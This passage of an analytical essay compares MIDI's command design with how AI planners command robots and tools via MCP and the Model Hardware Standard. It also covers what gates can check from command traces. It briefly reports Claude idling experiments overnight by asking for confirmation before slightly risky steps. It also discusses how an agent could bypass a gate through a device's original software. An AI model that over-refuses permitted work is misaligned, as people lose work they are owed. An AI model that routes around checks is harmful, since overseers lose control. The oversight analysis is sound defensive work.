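This one quantity would nearly fill a MIDI line, which runs at 31,250 bits a second, even if every bit carried data. In practice it would not fit, because start and stop bits use a fifth of the capacity and a Pitch Bend message takes two bytes even with running status. The cable can therefore carry at most about 1,560 of these messages a second. Moore had also not yet counted the bow or a second string.

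Gareth Loy had judged MIDI more favourably in *Musicians Make a Standard* (1985). He argued that it was fast enough for keyboards, since a ten-note chord takes about 10 milliseconds to send, or about 7 with running status. He also thought that 200 samples a second would capture most musical gestures.

Moore accepted that listeners cannot reliably tell the order of two sounds less than about 30 milliseconds apart, but they can hear much smaller gaps as a change in the character of the sound. Two clicks 1 millisecond apart have a different apparent pitch from two clicks 2 milliseconds apart, and people recognize instruments largely by the first instant of each note. He also estimated that a pianist playing a grace note can separate two keystrokes by as little as 1.6 milliseconds. MIDI is barely fast enough to send single notes that close together, and it spreads a twelve-note chord over more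 than 11 milliseconds. The delay to each note also varies with the other messages on the line, so a player cannot learn to compensate for it.

Loy has the stronger argument about vibrato. At 200 readings a second, the pitch in Moore's example would move 12 hertz between readings, or about a fifth of a semitone. If the synthesizer holds each value until the next one arrives, listeners will probably hear steps. If it glides between values, 20 readings per cycle describe the vibrato well, and the stream uses about an eighth of the line's capacity. The 2,400 figure applies when the synthesizer does not fill the gaps between readings.

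Moore acknowledged that his broader estimates were guesses and wanted someone to make real measurements. He estimated that a fast two-handed sweep across the piano produces 704 events a second, but 88 notes in a quarter of a second is a rate of only 352 a second unless key releases are also counted. He guessed that MIDI is three or four times too slow for a single performer playing one note at a time, and between ten and a thousand times too slow for a violinist's control over the strings at the busiest moments.

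His comparison with speech is more persuasive than these figures. High-fidelity digital speech takes more than 640,000 bits a second, and a good telephone line about 64,000. At around 8,000, the words are still intelligible, but listeners can no longer tell who is speaking or whether the speaker is angry. Plain text at normal speaking speed takes about 133 bits a second and keeps only the words. A robot command such as "put the cup on the shelf" is similar to plain text. It specifies the task but not how to carry it out, and this omission matters more when the cup is full.

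### Clipping, smearing and triggering

Musical information comes in bursts, because more happens on the beat than between beats. Moore described three ways to handle a burst that exceeds the channel's capacity. All of them reduce what he called control intimacy, the closeness of the link between a performer's movements and the resulting sound.

Clipping means discarding the readings a controller can't send. If the controller can send only every tenth reading of a moving wheel, it discards the other nine, and this happens when the player is moving the wheel fastest.

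Smearing means letting messages queue, so they all arrive, but late, like the notes of the chord that leave one by one. This blurs the attack in music, and in robotics it can also make a command wrong, because the scene may have changed since the planner observed it. The October 2026 technical report *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes this problem in a simulated household whose clock keeps running while the planner, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is thinking, so the planner's observations can be out of date before the robot acts on them.

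Triggering means storing the complicated part in the receiver beforehand and sending only a short message to start it. In most synthesizers, the maker or the musician prepares the curves that govern how a note swells, brightens and fades, and a Note On message starts them. The key's velocity might scale a whole curve, but the player has little influence over its shape. A three-byte message can therefore produce a rich, convincing piano sound. Moore complained that triggered sounds are repetitive because most of their detail is fixed before the performance.

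### Skill commands as triggering

A skill command, such as "pick up object 3", names a whole action and its object, and leaves the motion to the machine. This is triggering applied to a robot. The machine determines the arm's path, where to grip, how much force the fingers apply and the timing, and a program monitoring the interface cannot detect any of these.

A synthesizer's stored curve is the same every time, whereas a robot's skill may use cameras and touch sensors to adapt to the object in front of it. This makes the skill more useful, but the same command can then produce very different motions, so it is a poorer guide to what the arm will do.

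The reason for triggering has also changed, because the slow part in 1983 was the cable and now it is the planner. Forty joint positions of 16 bits each, sent 200 times a second, come to 128,000 bits a second, which is about four times what a MIDI line carries but very little for an ordinary network cable. The November 2026 review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* describes a common arrangement in which a vision-language model interprets the task 7 to 10 times a second, while a much smaller network moves the robot 120 to 200 times a second. The small network can keep up with the motors but plans poorly. Large general-purpose models are slower still. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* reports that GPT-6 Astra uses nearly an hour of computation and tool use per attempt on LIBERO-Long++, a set of simulated tabletop tasks that the model completes more than 97 percent of the time.

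If speed were the only obstacle, a fast enough planner could set the joints itself without using skill commands. The same report describes tests of whether finer control helps when the planner has time to think. The tests used RoboDojo, another simulated benchmark, and varied what GPT-6 Astra could send. In some runs, the planner worked with a learned controller, a neural network trained to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. The report measures usage in tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes.

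| How the planner controls the robot | Success rate | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Sets joint angles | 9.72% | 1.120 |
| Sets target positions for the gripper | 15.56% | 2.560 |
| Gives a direction and a distance | 18.06% | 1.908 |
| Sets subgoals for the learned controller, which acts without review | 5.83% | 0.387 |
| Reviews each movement the controller proposes | 23.61% | 7.664 |
| Reviews four proposed movements at a time | 25.83% | 2.796 |

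Joint angles specify the robot's posture most fully, but the planner did worst with them when it controlled the robot directly. The researchers suggest that there is a gap between how such models reason and the numbers that robots use. So allowing more detailed commands doesn't automatically recover the lost detail, because the planner also has to be able to supply it. The planner did slightly better with directions and distances, which are much like RoboDawn's commands, than with target positions, though a difference of two and a half percentage points on one benchmark is weak evidence.

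When the planner set subgoals for the learned controller to carry out, the arrangement closest to a MIDI keyboard and synthesizer, the success rate was no better than the 6.91 percent the controller achieved alone. The rate rose about fourfold when software converted the controller's proposed joint movements into gripper movements and the planner could accept, change or reject them before they were carried out. This controller was already weak on RoboDojo, so the test puts delegation at a disadvantage. With a more reliable controller, the planner would have less to correct.

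### Skills and programs

The narrowest interface in use gives the planner a fixed menu of skills. In SayCan, a system from 2022, a language model scores descriptions of skills the robot has already learned, and a second score estimates how likely each skill is to succeed from the current position. The robot runs the skill with the best combined score. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) places SayCan at one end of a spectrum. Newer systems give the planner typed calls, which are structured messages with named fields. Harness VLA, for example, lets a planner call ordinary motion routines and a learned controller in the same format.

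A person can quickly read a call that tells a robot hand to grasp an object, and a program can check each field against a list of allowed values, but neither can tell from the call how the fingers will close. The call may look the same whether it runs a hand-written routine or a neural network, although an engineer can inspect the routine's code and can only test the network's behaviour.

At the other end of the spectrum, the planner writes a program that calls perception and movement functions and selects actions as it runs. The program is longer than a skill command, but it states its conditions explicitly, such as approaching from the left if the handle is to the left. It also remains after the attempt, so someone can find the faulty line and change it. ASPIRE, a system described by Li and colleagues, records each call a robot program makes, with images from before and after, and uses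 these records to repair the code. On a benchmark of altered tabletop tasks, this recording and repair process, together with a library of saved fixes, raised average success from 14 to 62 percent. Here, readable commands helped the machine improve, in addition to any benefit to a human supervisor.

Programs are weaker on contact and timing. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, when the planner's own calls are the only feedback loop, the robot cannot respond to a slipping object until the next round of reasoning. Some designs put a faster loop inside the program. In *HuGo* (2026), a language model writes code that reads the robot's observations as it runs and sends bounded commands, such as a hand position, to a learned controller that moves a humanoid's whole body. The code is readable, but it can look reasonable and still fail because the body does not follow the commands exactly or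 contact goes differently than the code assumed.

### Instructions in ordinary language

In Google DeepMind's current robots, the planner instructs the controller in English. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a controller that turns images and language into movements of an entire humanoid. When asked to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf, the robot walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and puts it down. A separate planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, breaks longer jobs into steps, passes them to the controller and tracks progress. Developers can declare the controller, or another robot's movement functions, as tools for the planner to call.

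A person reading the traffic at this boundary would easily understand the task. A program could search the text for forbidden words, but judging what an unfamiliar sentence will make the robot do requires understanding both the language and the controller. The instruction also leaves out the route, the grip and the speed, just as a skill command does.

The planner has to watch the robot to find out whether a step is finished. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model identifies when a key event happens, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3 percent accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. It assigns video frames to the correct one of five stages of progress 57.4 percent of the time. An error of about a second is small enough for deciding when to start the next step but far too large for controlling a grip, since a controller running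 at 200 steps a second would take about 190 steps in that time.

Using English also makes the interface seem wider than it may be. *The Human–VLA Communication Gap* (2026) reports that the instructions in robot training data are much narrower and more repetitive than ordinary speech, and reduces them to recurring templates with slots for an action, an object and a destination. A controller trained on such data may in effect accept a three-field message, somewhat like MIDI's, but without a specification that lists the permitted values. The robot may not do what a sentence outside the familiar patterns describes, even though the sentence is well formed.

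In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, Chen, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) show how missing detail can make a robot repeat a mistake. They told a robot arm to put a hammer on a towel, and it went for a mushroom instead. A planner limited to naming subtasks could recognize the mistake and order the robot to drop the mushroom. But it could then only repeat the command to reach for the hammer, and the arm made the same error. The planner had the information that the hammer was further to the right, but no command for passing it to the arm.

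Their remedy was to train the controller on commands at several levels, including whole tasks, subtasks, simple motions such as "move left", points in the camera image, paths for the gripper to follow, and combinations of these. They generated nearly two million such commands automatically from existing recordings. A human operator who could use any type of command completed almost every task, despite having to wait at least two seconds between commands. Pointing worked best for objects the robot did not know by name, and motions worked best for instructions about spatial relations. Whole-task and subtask commands were reliable for familiar steps but were not the best in any category.

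The operator's success suggests that a planner can recover much of the lost detail without sending commands hundreds of times a second, if it can send a more specific command when the ordinary one fails. All of these commands are still text, and a program can check whether the point in "grasp at [x, y]" lies inside a permitted area, which it could not do with "grasp the hammer".

### Learned vectors

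In the third kind of link, the planner passes the controller a vector, a list of numbers whose meaning the two networks learn during training. The robot company Figure uses this method in its Helix systems. VIPS's *Figure Helix (Figure 02)* reports that the original version's planner runs about 7 to 9 times a second and its controller 200 times a second. The newer system, described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (January 2026), has three layers. The planner produces vectors that represent goals, the controller turns them into positions for every joint 200 times a second, and a third network handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

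Figure argues against dividing the work into fixed skills because a humanoid's actions do not separate cleanly. Lifting something changes the robot's balance, and taking a step changes what it can reach. Conventional systems walk, stop, steady themselves, reach, grasp and walk again, with slow and fragile hand-overs between stages. Helix 02 emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in one continuous four-minute run of 61 actions, closing a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. A designer listing skills in advance might not have thought of that. The demonstration shows that the robot can do the task, but Figure gives no success rate and no comparison with a readable link.

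HiRT, an earlier system that also uses a slow vision-language model to guide a fast controller, provides somewhat better evidence. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that HiRT doubled the control frequency, did about as well as before on static tasks and raised success on dynamic ones from 48 to 75 percent. The gain could come from the faster controller as much as from the vector, and the figures do not separate their effects.

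A person looking at the vector would see numbers with no agreed meaning. A program could record them and check their size. If the vector always has 512 numbers, each between −1 and 1, it meets the definition of a narrow interface. A gate could confirm that every vector was well-formed without being able to detect whether the robot was about to wash a plate or throw it. Premise 3 of the argument for AI should therefore add that narrowness makes commands usefully checkable only if each field has a meaning that the checker can interpret.

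Learned vectors also reduce compatibility. The planner and controller learn the code together, as *Neuro Inspired Robotics* points out, so a planner from another company could not use it without further training. Each pairing of N planners and M machines would again need its own adapter. English is more compatible. Gemini Robotics ER 2, for example, can send its instructions to different controllers, although each has to interpret them well enough to act.

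### What remains readable

A lower-level stream of commands specifies more of the motion than a higher-level command, but it is harder to read and obscures the task. Someone could check 200 sets of joint positions a second against limits on speed and reach without learning whether the robot was handing over a knife or putting it away. Learned vectors don't fit this ordering, because a reader can see neither the task nor the motion in them.

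| What the planner sends | What a person can read | What a program can check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill command | the action and its object | every field, against a list | path, grip, force and timing |
| Program | the procedure and its conditions | which functions it calls, and limits on their inputs | how the robot's body will respond |
| Sentence | the task | little, without a model to interpret it | path, grip, force and timing |
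| Point or gripper path | where the robot should go | whether the place is permitted | usually force and timing |
| Learned vector | nothing directly | the number and range of the values | any agreed meaning |
| Joint positions | the motion, with some effort | the range and speed of each joint | the task |

The case for learned links is strongest where contact and balance matter. According to *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, words carry little information about exact position and none about contact or timing. The physical trials in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* are consistent with this. Without ready-made skills for picking, placing or inserting, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, two of four attempts to fold cloth on one arm, and none of 11 attempts to insert a plug across three robots. A planner that sends a position and then waits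 has much the same difficulty inserting a plug as a MIDI keyboard has playing a violin part. A fast controller with a sense of touch is a plausible remedy, though a learned vector is only one way to direct it.

Fixed commands work better when the job consists of familiar, separable steps, or when people need to know what the planner ordered. They let a company replace the planner or the robot without retraining the other, and an engineer can trace a failure to a particular command. Some designers also keep the planner's decisions readable in driving, where the fast part of the system has to react within moments. In Senna, a system described in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a vision-language model outputs its decision in words, and a separate network converts it into a path for the car.

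The choice need not be the same for a whole task. *Stage by Stage* (2026) describes a robot system that switches between explicit code and a learned controller within a single step, so that code can handle the approach and the learned controller can handle the contact. A system with an opaque link can also have readable links below it. Helix 02's controller sends joint positions to the balancing network 200 times a second, and a program placed between the two could limit how far and how fast each arm moves without being able to read the vector that started the movement.

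## How AI systems send commands to tools and machines today

Designers of AI interfaces rely on a language model's ability to read explanations, which has let them skip much of the advance agreement that MIDI needed. MIDI's makers had to agree beforehand on what every byte meant because a synthesizer cannot work out the meaning of an unfamiliar message.

### One MCP call

In the Model Context Protocol, a server is a program that offers tools, such as a weather service or a database. A client is the part of a chat or coding application that connects a model to servers. The specification's section on tool calls, *Tools* (2026), uses a weather lookup as its main example.

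The client first requests a list of tools from the server, which returns a definition of each one. The weather tool's definition has a name (get_weather), a short description in English, and an input schema. The schema is a machine-readable description of the fields a call must have and the values they may take. Here it requires one field, location, which must be a string of text. The text should be a city or a zip code, according to a note in English, but the schema would accept any string.

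The client shows these definitions to the model. If a user asks about the weather in New York, the model chooses the tool and fills in the location, and the client sends the call. The server returns a line of text with the temperature and conditions, plus a flag for errors. A server can also publish a schema for its results, so the client can check that the temperature is a number.

A MIDI receiver silently ignores messages it can't use, whereas an MCP server has to respond. If a call names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error. If a call requests a flight on a date that has already passed, the server returns an explanation, and the model can correct the date and try again. The schema alone would not catch this mistake, because past and future dates have the same format.

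### A robot arm and a piano key

Suppose a laboratory writes an MCP server for a small robot arm. It might define this tool:

```
{
  "name": "move_arm",
  "description": "Moves the gripper in a straight line.
                  Do not use while anyone is at the bench.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "direction": {"enum": ["left", "right", "forward",
                             "back", "up", "down"]},
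      "distance_cm": {"type": "integer",
                      "minimum": 1, "maximum": 20},
      "speed": {"enum": ["slow", "normal"]}
    },
    "required": ["direction", "distance_cm", "speed"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

To move the gripper 15 centimetres to the left, the client sends:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "move_arm",
   "arguments": {"direction": "left",
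                 "distance_cm": 15, "speed": "slow"}}}
```

Without spaces, the call takes 140 bytes, and MCP now requires identifying data with each request as well. A MIDI cable would take about 45 milliseconds to carry the 140 bytes and one millisecond to carry a note. On an ordinary network, the difference is too small to matter.

| | MIDI message 90 3C 40 | move_arm call | What it takes to check the call |
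|---|---|---|---|
| Type of command | Note On, one of seven types that all makers share | move_arm, a name the laboratory chose | a program with the server's list of tools |
| Values | key 60 and velocity 64, each between 0 and 127 | left, 15 and slow | a program with the schema |
| Meaning of the values | key 60 is middle C | centimetres, to judge by the field's name; left from an unstated viewpoint | a reader of English, who may still have to ask whose left |
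| Conditions of use | none | nobody at the bench | a reader of English who can also see the bench |
| Reply | none | a result or an error | a program, if the server publishes a schema for results |

The schema allows six directions, 20 distances and two speeds, or 240 different calls. MIDI has 1,314,816 channel messages, so by this measure the tool is far narrower than MIDI. But if the laboratory adds an optional free-text note field with no length limit, the number of possible calls becomes infinite.

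The specification's examples include a very broad tool that runs database queries. It takes the region and the query as plain strings, so a query that counts a company's customers and one that deletes them are both well-formed. A program has to understand the query language to tell them apart.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how a client asks for a list of tools, calls one and receives the result. Each server's developer defines the tools themselves. Two servers can both offer a tool named "search" with different fields, and two laboratories' move_arm tools might measure distance in different units. A synthesizer could not have used commands that varied this way, but a model can read a tool's definition before first calling it. MCP is a little like a version of MIDI in which every instrument uses only System Exclusive messages, whose contents are defined by the manufacturer,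 and sends a description of them first.

MCP has nevertheless spread very quickly since it appeared in 2024. Its main software kits are downloaded nearly half a billion times a month, according to its July 2026 release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Many of those downloads are presumably automatic, so they are a poor guide to the number of users, but they show that a common interface can spread without a small vocabulary. MCP still fits the revised account of why MIDI spread, since it requires little of each tool and has large companies behind it.

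### The revision of July 2026

Before the specification of 28 July 2026, an MCP client and server began with a handshake to identify themselves, and the server could treat later requests as part of the same session. The new specification removes both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version and a description of the client, so any of several identical servers can answer it. Unlike a MIDI message shortened by running status, an MCP request can be interpreted without the messages that came before it.

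A tool call may still refer to earlier events. If a shopping service has to keep a basket between calls, it creates an identifier, such as bsk_a1b2c3, and the model includes it in each later call. A program that inspects only one call can see that an item is going into that basket but not what is already there.

Clients must also put the tool's name in the header of each web request, where a gate can read it without opening the rest of the message. Optional features are now formally defined as extensions, including one for long-running tasks, and the maintainers promise at least twelve months' notice before removing anything. They can make more changes than MIDI's committee could because most MCP developers can install an update, though the maintainers admit that some will have work to do.

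A smaller change makes precise limits easier to write. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog (2026), schemas may now use the whole vocabulary of the current JSON Schema standard, including conditional rules. With such a rule, the laboratory could allow normal speed only for movements of up to 5 centimetres, which would reduce the 240 possible calls to 150. It could also leave the schema as a single string. An author can make an MCP interface as narrow as MIDI, but the protocol doesn't require or encourage it.

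### Labels for risky tools

Since a client can't know in advance what an unfamiliar tool does, MCP lets the server's author attach labels called annotations. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), a post by the Model Context Protocol's maintainers, explains the four that describe behaviour. They indicate whether a tool only reads data, whether its changes may be destructive, whether repeating the same call is harmless, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. If the author leaves them out, the client should assume the riskier case for each.

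A client might run tools labeled "read-only" without asking the user and show a warning before it runs tools labeled "destructive". The server's author declares these labels, and nobody has to verify them, so a malicious author can label a tool "read-only" and have it delete files without any warning to the user. A false "read-only" label is therefore more dangerous than a false "destructive" label, which only makes the user click through an unnecessary warning.

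Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem when the labels were first proposed, and wondered what a client could do with information it can't trust. The maintainers decided to call every label a hint and require clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably base rules on the labels those servers provide. For anyone else, the maintainers recommend enforcing important limits by other means, such as blocking a tool's access to the network.

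Even an honest author would have difficulty labelling move_arm. It can't be labelled harmless to repeat, because two moves of 15 centimetres take the gripper 30 centimetres. A tool that sent the gripper to a fixed position could carry that label, since the second call would change nothing. Whether a movement is destructive depends on what is in the way, but the label is the same for every call. According to Model Context Protocol, a working group on annotations is still considering whether to allow labels that change from one call to the next.

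A tool's risk also depends on which other tools the agent has. The maintainers give the example of a tool that searches a user's email, which is fairly safe until the same agent can also send data to strangers. A label on the search tool cannot show this risk, because the tool's author doesn't know what else the user has installed.

In practice, clients make little use of the labels. The maintainers know of no client that lets users filter tools by label. The closest feature in regular use is a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17 percent of the server's users turn on.

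### The Model Hardware Standard

Anthropic opened the Model Hardware Standard to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026, as a research preview. The standard began as a collaboration with Janelia, a biomedical research campus in Virginia, and works with models from any company.

Its main component is a driver, software that translates between a computer and a device. The driver has two basic commands. "Read" gets a value, such as a temperature, and "write" sets one. The driver also announces the device on the network in a standard format, so an agent can find it.

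The two commands can cover many actions, despite being fewer than MIDI's seven, because most of the meaning is in the name of the value that the agent reads or writes. Setting a laser's power and setting the angle of a robot's elbow are both writes, much as MIDI's Control Change serves for many different controls. An agent that knows how to write a value still has to find out which values a particular machine lets it write and what each write will do.

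MHS supplies this information through tags in ordinary language. For instance, an agent needs to know a robot arm's weight to move the arm safely, but the arm's software may not provide it. The user can type in such facts or answer an agent's questions about the equipment. The driver then produces a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. Before this, much of the information was in paper manuals or in operators' heads.

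The agent can send its MHS commands through MCP, a command line or a program, so MHS is more than a set of MCP tools.

Safety measures apply at several levels. Whoever sets up a device can declare limits, such as a maximum speed for an arm or, in an example from SiliconANGLE, a maximum strength for a laser that might damage a sample. They can also declare emergency stops and interlocks, which block dangerous actions regardless of the command. MHS enforces all of these at the device, independently of the model. Universal Robots' *Testing Agentic Physical AI on UR Cobots* adds that the company's own safety system still has final control, so the MHS limits are there to stop an agent earlier. In the company's test, Claude Opus 4.8 found four robot arms on a network and had them pass objects to one another.

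The only published test of these protections seems to be from Carnegie Mellon University. According to noze's *Model Hardware Standard*, researchers there deliberately created six faults, including a missing sample plate, a disconnected camera and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved. This is encouraging, but six cases is a small sample, and the people who built the setup chose them.

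It is also unclear how a driver turns a sentence about an arm into a limit it can enforce. Two days after the announcement, noze could not find a public text of the standard or a written security model. The answer may soon have legal consequences in Europe, where a new Machinery Regulation will cover AI-based safety functions from 20 January 2027. TNW's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* suggests that a file limiting an arm's speed and angles could count as a safety function. If so, the manufacturer of a high-risk machine could no longer simply declare that the file complies.

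### What the trials found

QuEra, a company that builds quantum computers, has published the most detailed results. Its machines control atoms with lasers that must hold an extremely precise frequency. Vibration or a temperature change can knock a laser off that frequency, and it may then settle at a wrong one where it appears stable. To correct this, an expert makes a coarse adjustment, then finer ones, and checks the result against an absolute reference. The work takes 5 to 10 minutes, sometimes after a drive to the laboratory at night.

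QuEra's *Holding the Light* (2026) describes how Claude used MHS to work on the problem on a test bench with about $700,000 of equipment. Claude tried recovery procedures on the real laser, read the instruments and revised its code. According to noze, four instances of Claude divided the work: one proposed a change, one wrote it into the program, one ran the program and one read the log. They repeated this cycle hundreds of times overnight.

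QuEra then tested the finished program on seven kinds of disturbance, a hundred times each. The program recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 trials and never reported success when it had failed. Most recoveries took less than six seconds, and the hardest took 10 to 14. Over the weeks of the pilot, the laser slipped 43 times by itself, and the system recovered it every time.

According to noze, an earlier program by four QuEra specialists worked 58 percent of the time and took about 150 seconds per attempt. How much human work the agent saved is less certain, because noze says the specialists took several months and QuEra says they took two to three weeks.

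Claude also adjusted the twelve settings that keep the laser steady, testing about 12,500 combinations without ever shifting it to a wrong frequency. Measurements on an independent instrument showed that its settings performed as well as an experienced specialist's across most of the range. They also removed a source of noise near 220 kilohertz that the specialist had missed.

The 695 recoveries are evidence about an ordinary script that Claude wrote, not about Claude sending commands one by one. Engineers can read the script, and it runs without any AI, but the tuning still needs the model.

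At Genentech, a biotechnology company, Claude coordinated a liquid handler, a robot arm and a plate reader to measure the protein in samples. It worked out transfer speeds of about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for a protein solution, both of which Genentech's experts thought reasonable. Claude also recovered by itself when the machine failed to pick up a pipette tip.

Claude handled bubbles badly. Thick solutions foam, which can make the machine's sensors misread. Claude took the resulting errors for software faults and retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more foam. People had to explain that the problem was physical and that Claude should move to a clean well and mix less. Claude did so for the rest of the run, and the team saved the advice as a reusable skill.

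QuEra's engineers similarly found that Claude could not diagnose faults in the physical equipment, which it knew only through software. It also tended to stop and ask for confirmation before any step that seemed slightly risky, so some experiments sat idle all night. The engineers preferred this to too little caution. Anthropic says that Claude's understanding of space and physical processes still requires expert oversight because it has learned about the world from text and images.

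The savings in setup time are impressive if they hold up elsewhere. At Carnegie Mellon, the equipment was spread over three computers with incompatible interfaces, and the plate reader could be operated only through a graphical interface. Writing all the drivers and the software to coordinate them took about eight hours, where a supplier would usually need several weeks. But the partners reported these savings themselves, and they compared MHS only with custom integration, not with another standard.

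### Earlier device standards

Standards for integrating such devices already exist, so Anthropic's announcement goes too far in stating that there has been no standardized way to do it. SiLA 2 has been available for laboratory instruments since 2018, and developers still maintain it. Each instrument publishes a machine-readable list of "features", or groups of related commands and readings. Factories have OPC UA, an international standard. BSI, the British standards body, describes one part of it as a unified view of devices, whatever their underlying protocols. In robotics, many developers use ROS 2, open-source software that lets programs exchange messages with typed fields. It also has a format for long-running actions, which report their progress and can be cancelled.

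Standards have been available, but not everyone has used them. *An information model for modular robots* (2018), which proposed common descriptions for robot parts using the original ROS, attributed this to the structure of the industry. Most robot makers built whole systems by themselves and rarely collaborated, and no single company could set a standard for the rest. MIDI's five founders had solved this same problem. Universal Robots, Amazon Web Services and several instrument makers support MHS, though many of them are still only testing it.

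| Interface | What everyone shares | What each maker or author defines | Where the rest is explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDI | message types and their fields | the sounds, and the contents of System Exclusive | the printed manual |
| SiLA 2 | how instruments describe and run their functions | most commands and readings | a machine-readable feature file |
| OPC UA | how to model a device and its data | the device's own data and functions | a machine-readable model |
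| ROS 2 | how programs exchange messages, and some common message types | further message types | message definitions and documentation |
| MCP | how to list and call tools | the tools and their fields | a schema and English descriptions |
| MHS | read, write and device discovery | what an agent can read or set, and the limits | a reference file drawn partly from English tags |

In noze's view, MHS adds a description written for a model to read, including physical facts and safety limits. This makes it easier to connect a new device, since its maker doesn't have to use the same names as everyone else. But devices still aren't interchangeable: if a laboratory replaces one centrifuge with another, the new one may have different settings under different names, and an agent has to read the new description and adapt.

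One of the partners, Tetsuwan Scientific, has built a software layer on top that works more like MIDI. A scientist can ask for a sample to be spun at 15,000 revolutions per minute for five minutes without naming a centrifuge. The software finds a suitable machine on the network and converts the request into that machine's settings, so the receiver supplies the details, as with Note On. This works because centrifuges, like synthesizer keyboards, all do much the same thing.

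### Programs in place of single calls

An agent that makes one call at a time has to read each result before it chooses the next step. To measure 96 samples, it might make 96 calls and read every result, though most need no thought. A script can measure all the samples in one loop, so the model only has to read the finished table. Scripts also cost less to run than step-by-step reasoning, as SiliconANGLE points out, and they can react much faster than the model.

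In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude moved a laser slightly, looked at the beam through a camera and repeated this until it understood the effect of each adjustment. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser without further reasoning, so "align the laser" became a single command. Claude had built this command, which no committee had defined, by combining reads and writes, as programmers do with Unix's basic operations.

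Such a system has a small, fixed set of basic commands and a growing set of programs built from them. People who want to know what the agent can do have to look at the programs, because they learn little from the list of basic commands.

Agents that program well also weaken one reason for a common standard, which is that each adapter takes specialists days or weeks to write. Anthropic has tested how fast Claude Opus 4.7 can connect to an unfamiliar robot dog and use it. The five tasks included getting data from the dog's camera and laser scanner and detecting a beach ball. A team of people helped by an earlier Claude needed 264 minutes, and a team without AI did not finish all five. Opus 4.7 working alone averaged just over 12 minutes. If an adapter takes only minutes to write, companies have much less need to agree on a format, though somebody still has to check that each adapter is correct.

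Purpose-built tools can still be better than letting an agent choose its own method. Luebbert and her colleagues asked several research agents to retrieve genetic sequences from a public virus database. Even the strongest models were not accurate enough to build reliable datasets. When the team gave them a tool designed for that database, accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent. This supports using narrow interfaces even where safety and compatibility are not concerns, because they give the agent fewer ways to get the job wrong.

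An engineer can check a program by reading and testing it before using it on the machine, whereas nobody knows what an agent's next call will be until the agent makes it. QuEra, for example, can take its time examining its laser program and then run the same version every day.

The drawback is that a reader can't always tell from a program's text which commands it will send. Suppose a program tells the laboratory's arm to move left one centimetre at a time until a sensor detects contact. The arm might stop after two steps or after fifty, depending on where the nearest object is and whether the sensor works. The schema's limit of 20 centimetres applies to each call, so the program can move the arm much further than that without breaking a rule.

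A gate can still inspect each movement command as the program sends it, and could add up the distances. But this works only if the program can't control the arm any other way. Many devices that get an MHS driver will keep the maker's original software interface, and an agent that can write a program for the driver can probably write one for the original interface too.

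## What can be checked from the commands alone

A gate on the command interface can check only the trace, which is the sequence of commands the planner has sent so far. It has no camera and no access to the planner's reasons. According to premise 3 of the argument for AI, narrow commands still make useful checks possible. This is true for rules whose violations show up in the trace, but provably false for other rules.

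### Four kinds of check

Suppose a laboratory connects a planner to a dispenser, a pump that delivers measured amounts of liquid. The planner can call three tools: one dispenses a given volume, one switches to another liquid, and one rinses the tube. The laboratory could set four kinds of rule, from the weakest to the strongest:

| Check | Rule for the dispenser | What the gate has to remember | Example of a refused call |
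|---|---|---|---|
| Format | a dispense call has one field, volume_ml, with a whole number in it | nothing | a volume of "plenty" |
| Range | 1 to 10 ml per call | nothing | 500 ml |
| Order | after a change of liquid, rinse before dispensing | whether a rinse is due | a dispense call straight after a change of liquid |
| Total | at most 50 ml in any hour | the times and volumes of recent calls | a sixth call for 10 ml within an hour |

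A schema can express the first two rules because they concern one call at a time. In MIDI, the format itself limits the range, since a seven-bit field cannot hold a number above 127. Checking the other two rules requires a program that keeps a record of earlier calls.

### Simple and rich grammars

An engineer can completely test a program that checks the format of MIDI's channel messages, leaving system messages aside. The program is always in one of six states: it has received nothing yet, it is waiting for the first or second of two data bytes, it is waiting for a single data byte, or it has just finished a message with one or two data bytes. A byte has 256 possible values, so testing every value in every state takes 1,536 cases and covers every possible stream, however long.

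JSON, the text format of MCP calls, is harder to check than MIDI because its brackets can nest to any depth, so a checker with a fixed number of states can't handle every message. A program can still check it by keeping a list of open brackets. The dispenser's calls have fixed fields and little nesting, so they are nearly as easy to check as MIDI.

If the planner may send whole computer programs, complete checking is impossible. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. When a program that otherwise dispenses nothing ends with an order for 60 ml, that order goes out only if the rest of the program finishes. A gate that could always predict the order could therefore solve Turing's problem. A gate can refuse every program it cannot prove harmless, but it will then refuse some harmless ones.

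*The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), by Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson, Sergey Bratus and Anna Shubina, argues that many attacks succeed because software starts acting on a message before establishing that the whole message is valid. Their approach, called language-theoretic security, is to give messages the simplest grammar that will do the job, check each message completely before acting on any of it, and refuse everything else. MIDI follows the advice about grammar but not the advice about refusal, because a receiver skips bytes it cannot use and carries on, which suits a synthesizer better than it would suit a gate.

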